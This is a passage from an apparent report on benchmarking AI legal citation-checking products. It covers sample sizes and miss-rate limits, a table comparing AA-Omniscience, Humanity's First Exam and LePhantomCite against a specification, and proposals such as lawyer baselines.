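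Under the 1% limit, the product could miss at most 8 of 1,500 unsupported citations. If the lawyers had wrongly labelled nine sound citations as unsupported, a perfect product would fail. A smaller test, with 299 unsupported citations and no misses allowed, would usually fail a product with a true miss rate of 0.4%. A firm that needs a 1% limit may be better off accepting the 5% test and having a lawyer read every case that matters to the outcome.

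### Three existing benchmarks against the specification

AA-Omniscience by Jackson and colleagues, Humanity's First Exam by Kelly and colleagues and LePhantomCite each meet part of the specification:

| Requirement | AA-Omniscience | Humanity's First Exam | LePhantomCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark set in advance | No | No | No |
| Real professional requests | No, a model wrote the questions from official sources | No, researchers wrote easy puzzles | Partly, most passages come from real briefs, with planted errors |
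| Product as customers use it | No, models without search | No, models without tools | Partly, agents with legal and web search |
| Repeats and rewordings | Not scored | Six runs of each of four related prompts | Not scored |
| Audited answer key | Corrected in October 2026 | Audited before release | Partly checked against Westlaw |
| Professionals on the same questions | No | No, but four people tried each original prompt | No |
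| Private questions | Most | About 80% | No |
| Who made it | A testing company | Google, which also makes some of the models | Princeton University |

The gaps exist partly because the benchmarks have different aims. Humanity's First Exam measures consistency on easy tasks, so it doesn't need to include lawyers' requests. LePhantomCite is public so that other researchers can build on it. The gaps become a problem when a vendor uses a score from such a benchmark to support a claim about professional work.

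Some gaps would be easy to close. Setting a pass mark takes very little work, and repeating questions takes only computing time. Artificial Analysis could also give its legal scores a human baseline by having practising lawyers answer a random 300 of its legal questions, first from memory and then with a database. At ten minutes a question for both attempts combined, that would take 50 hours.
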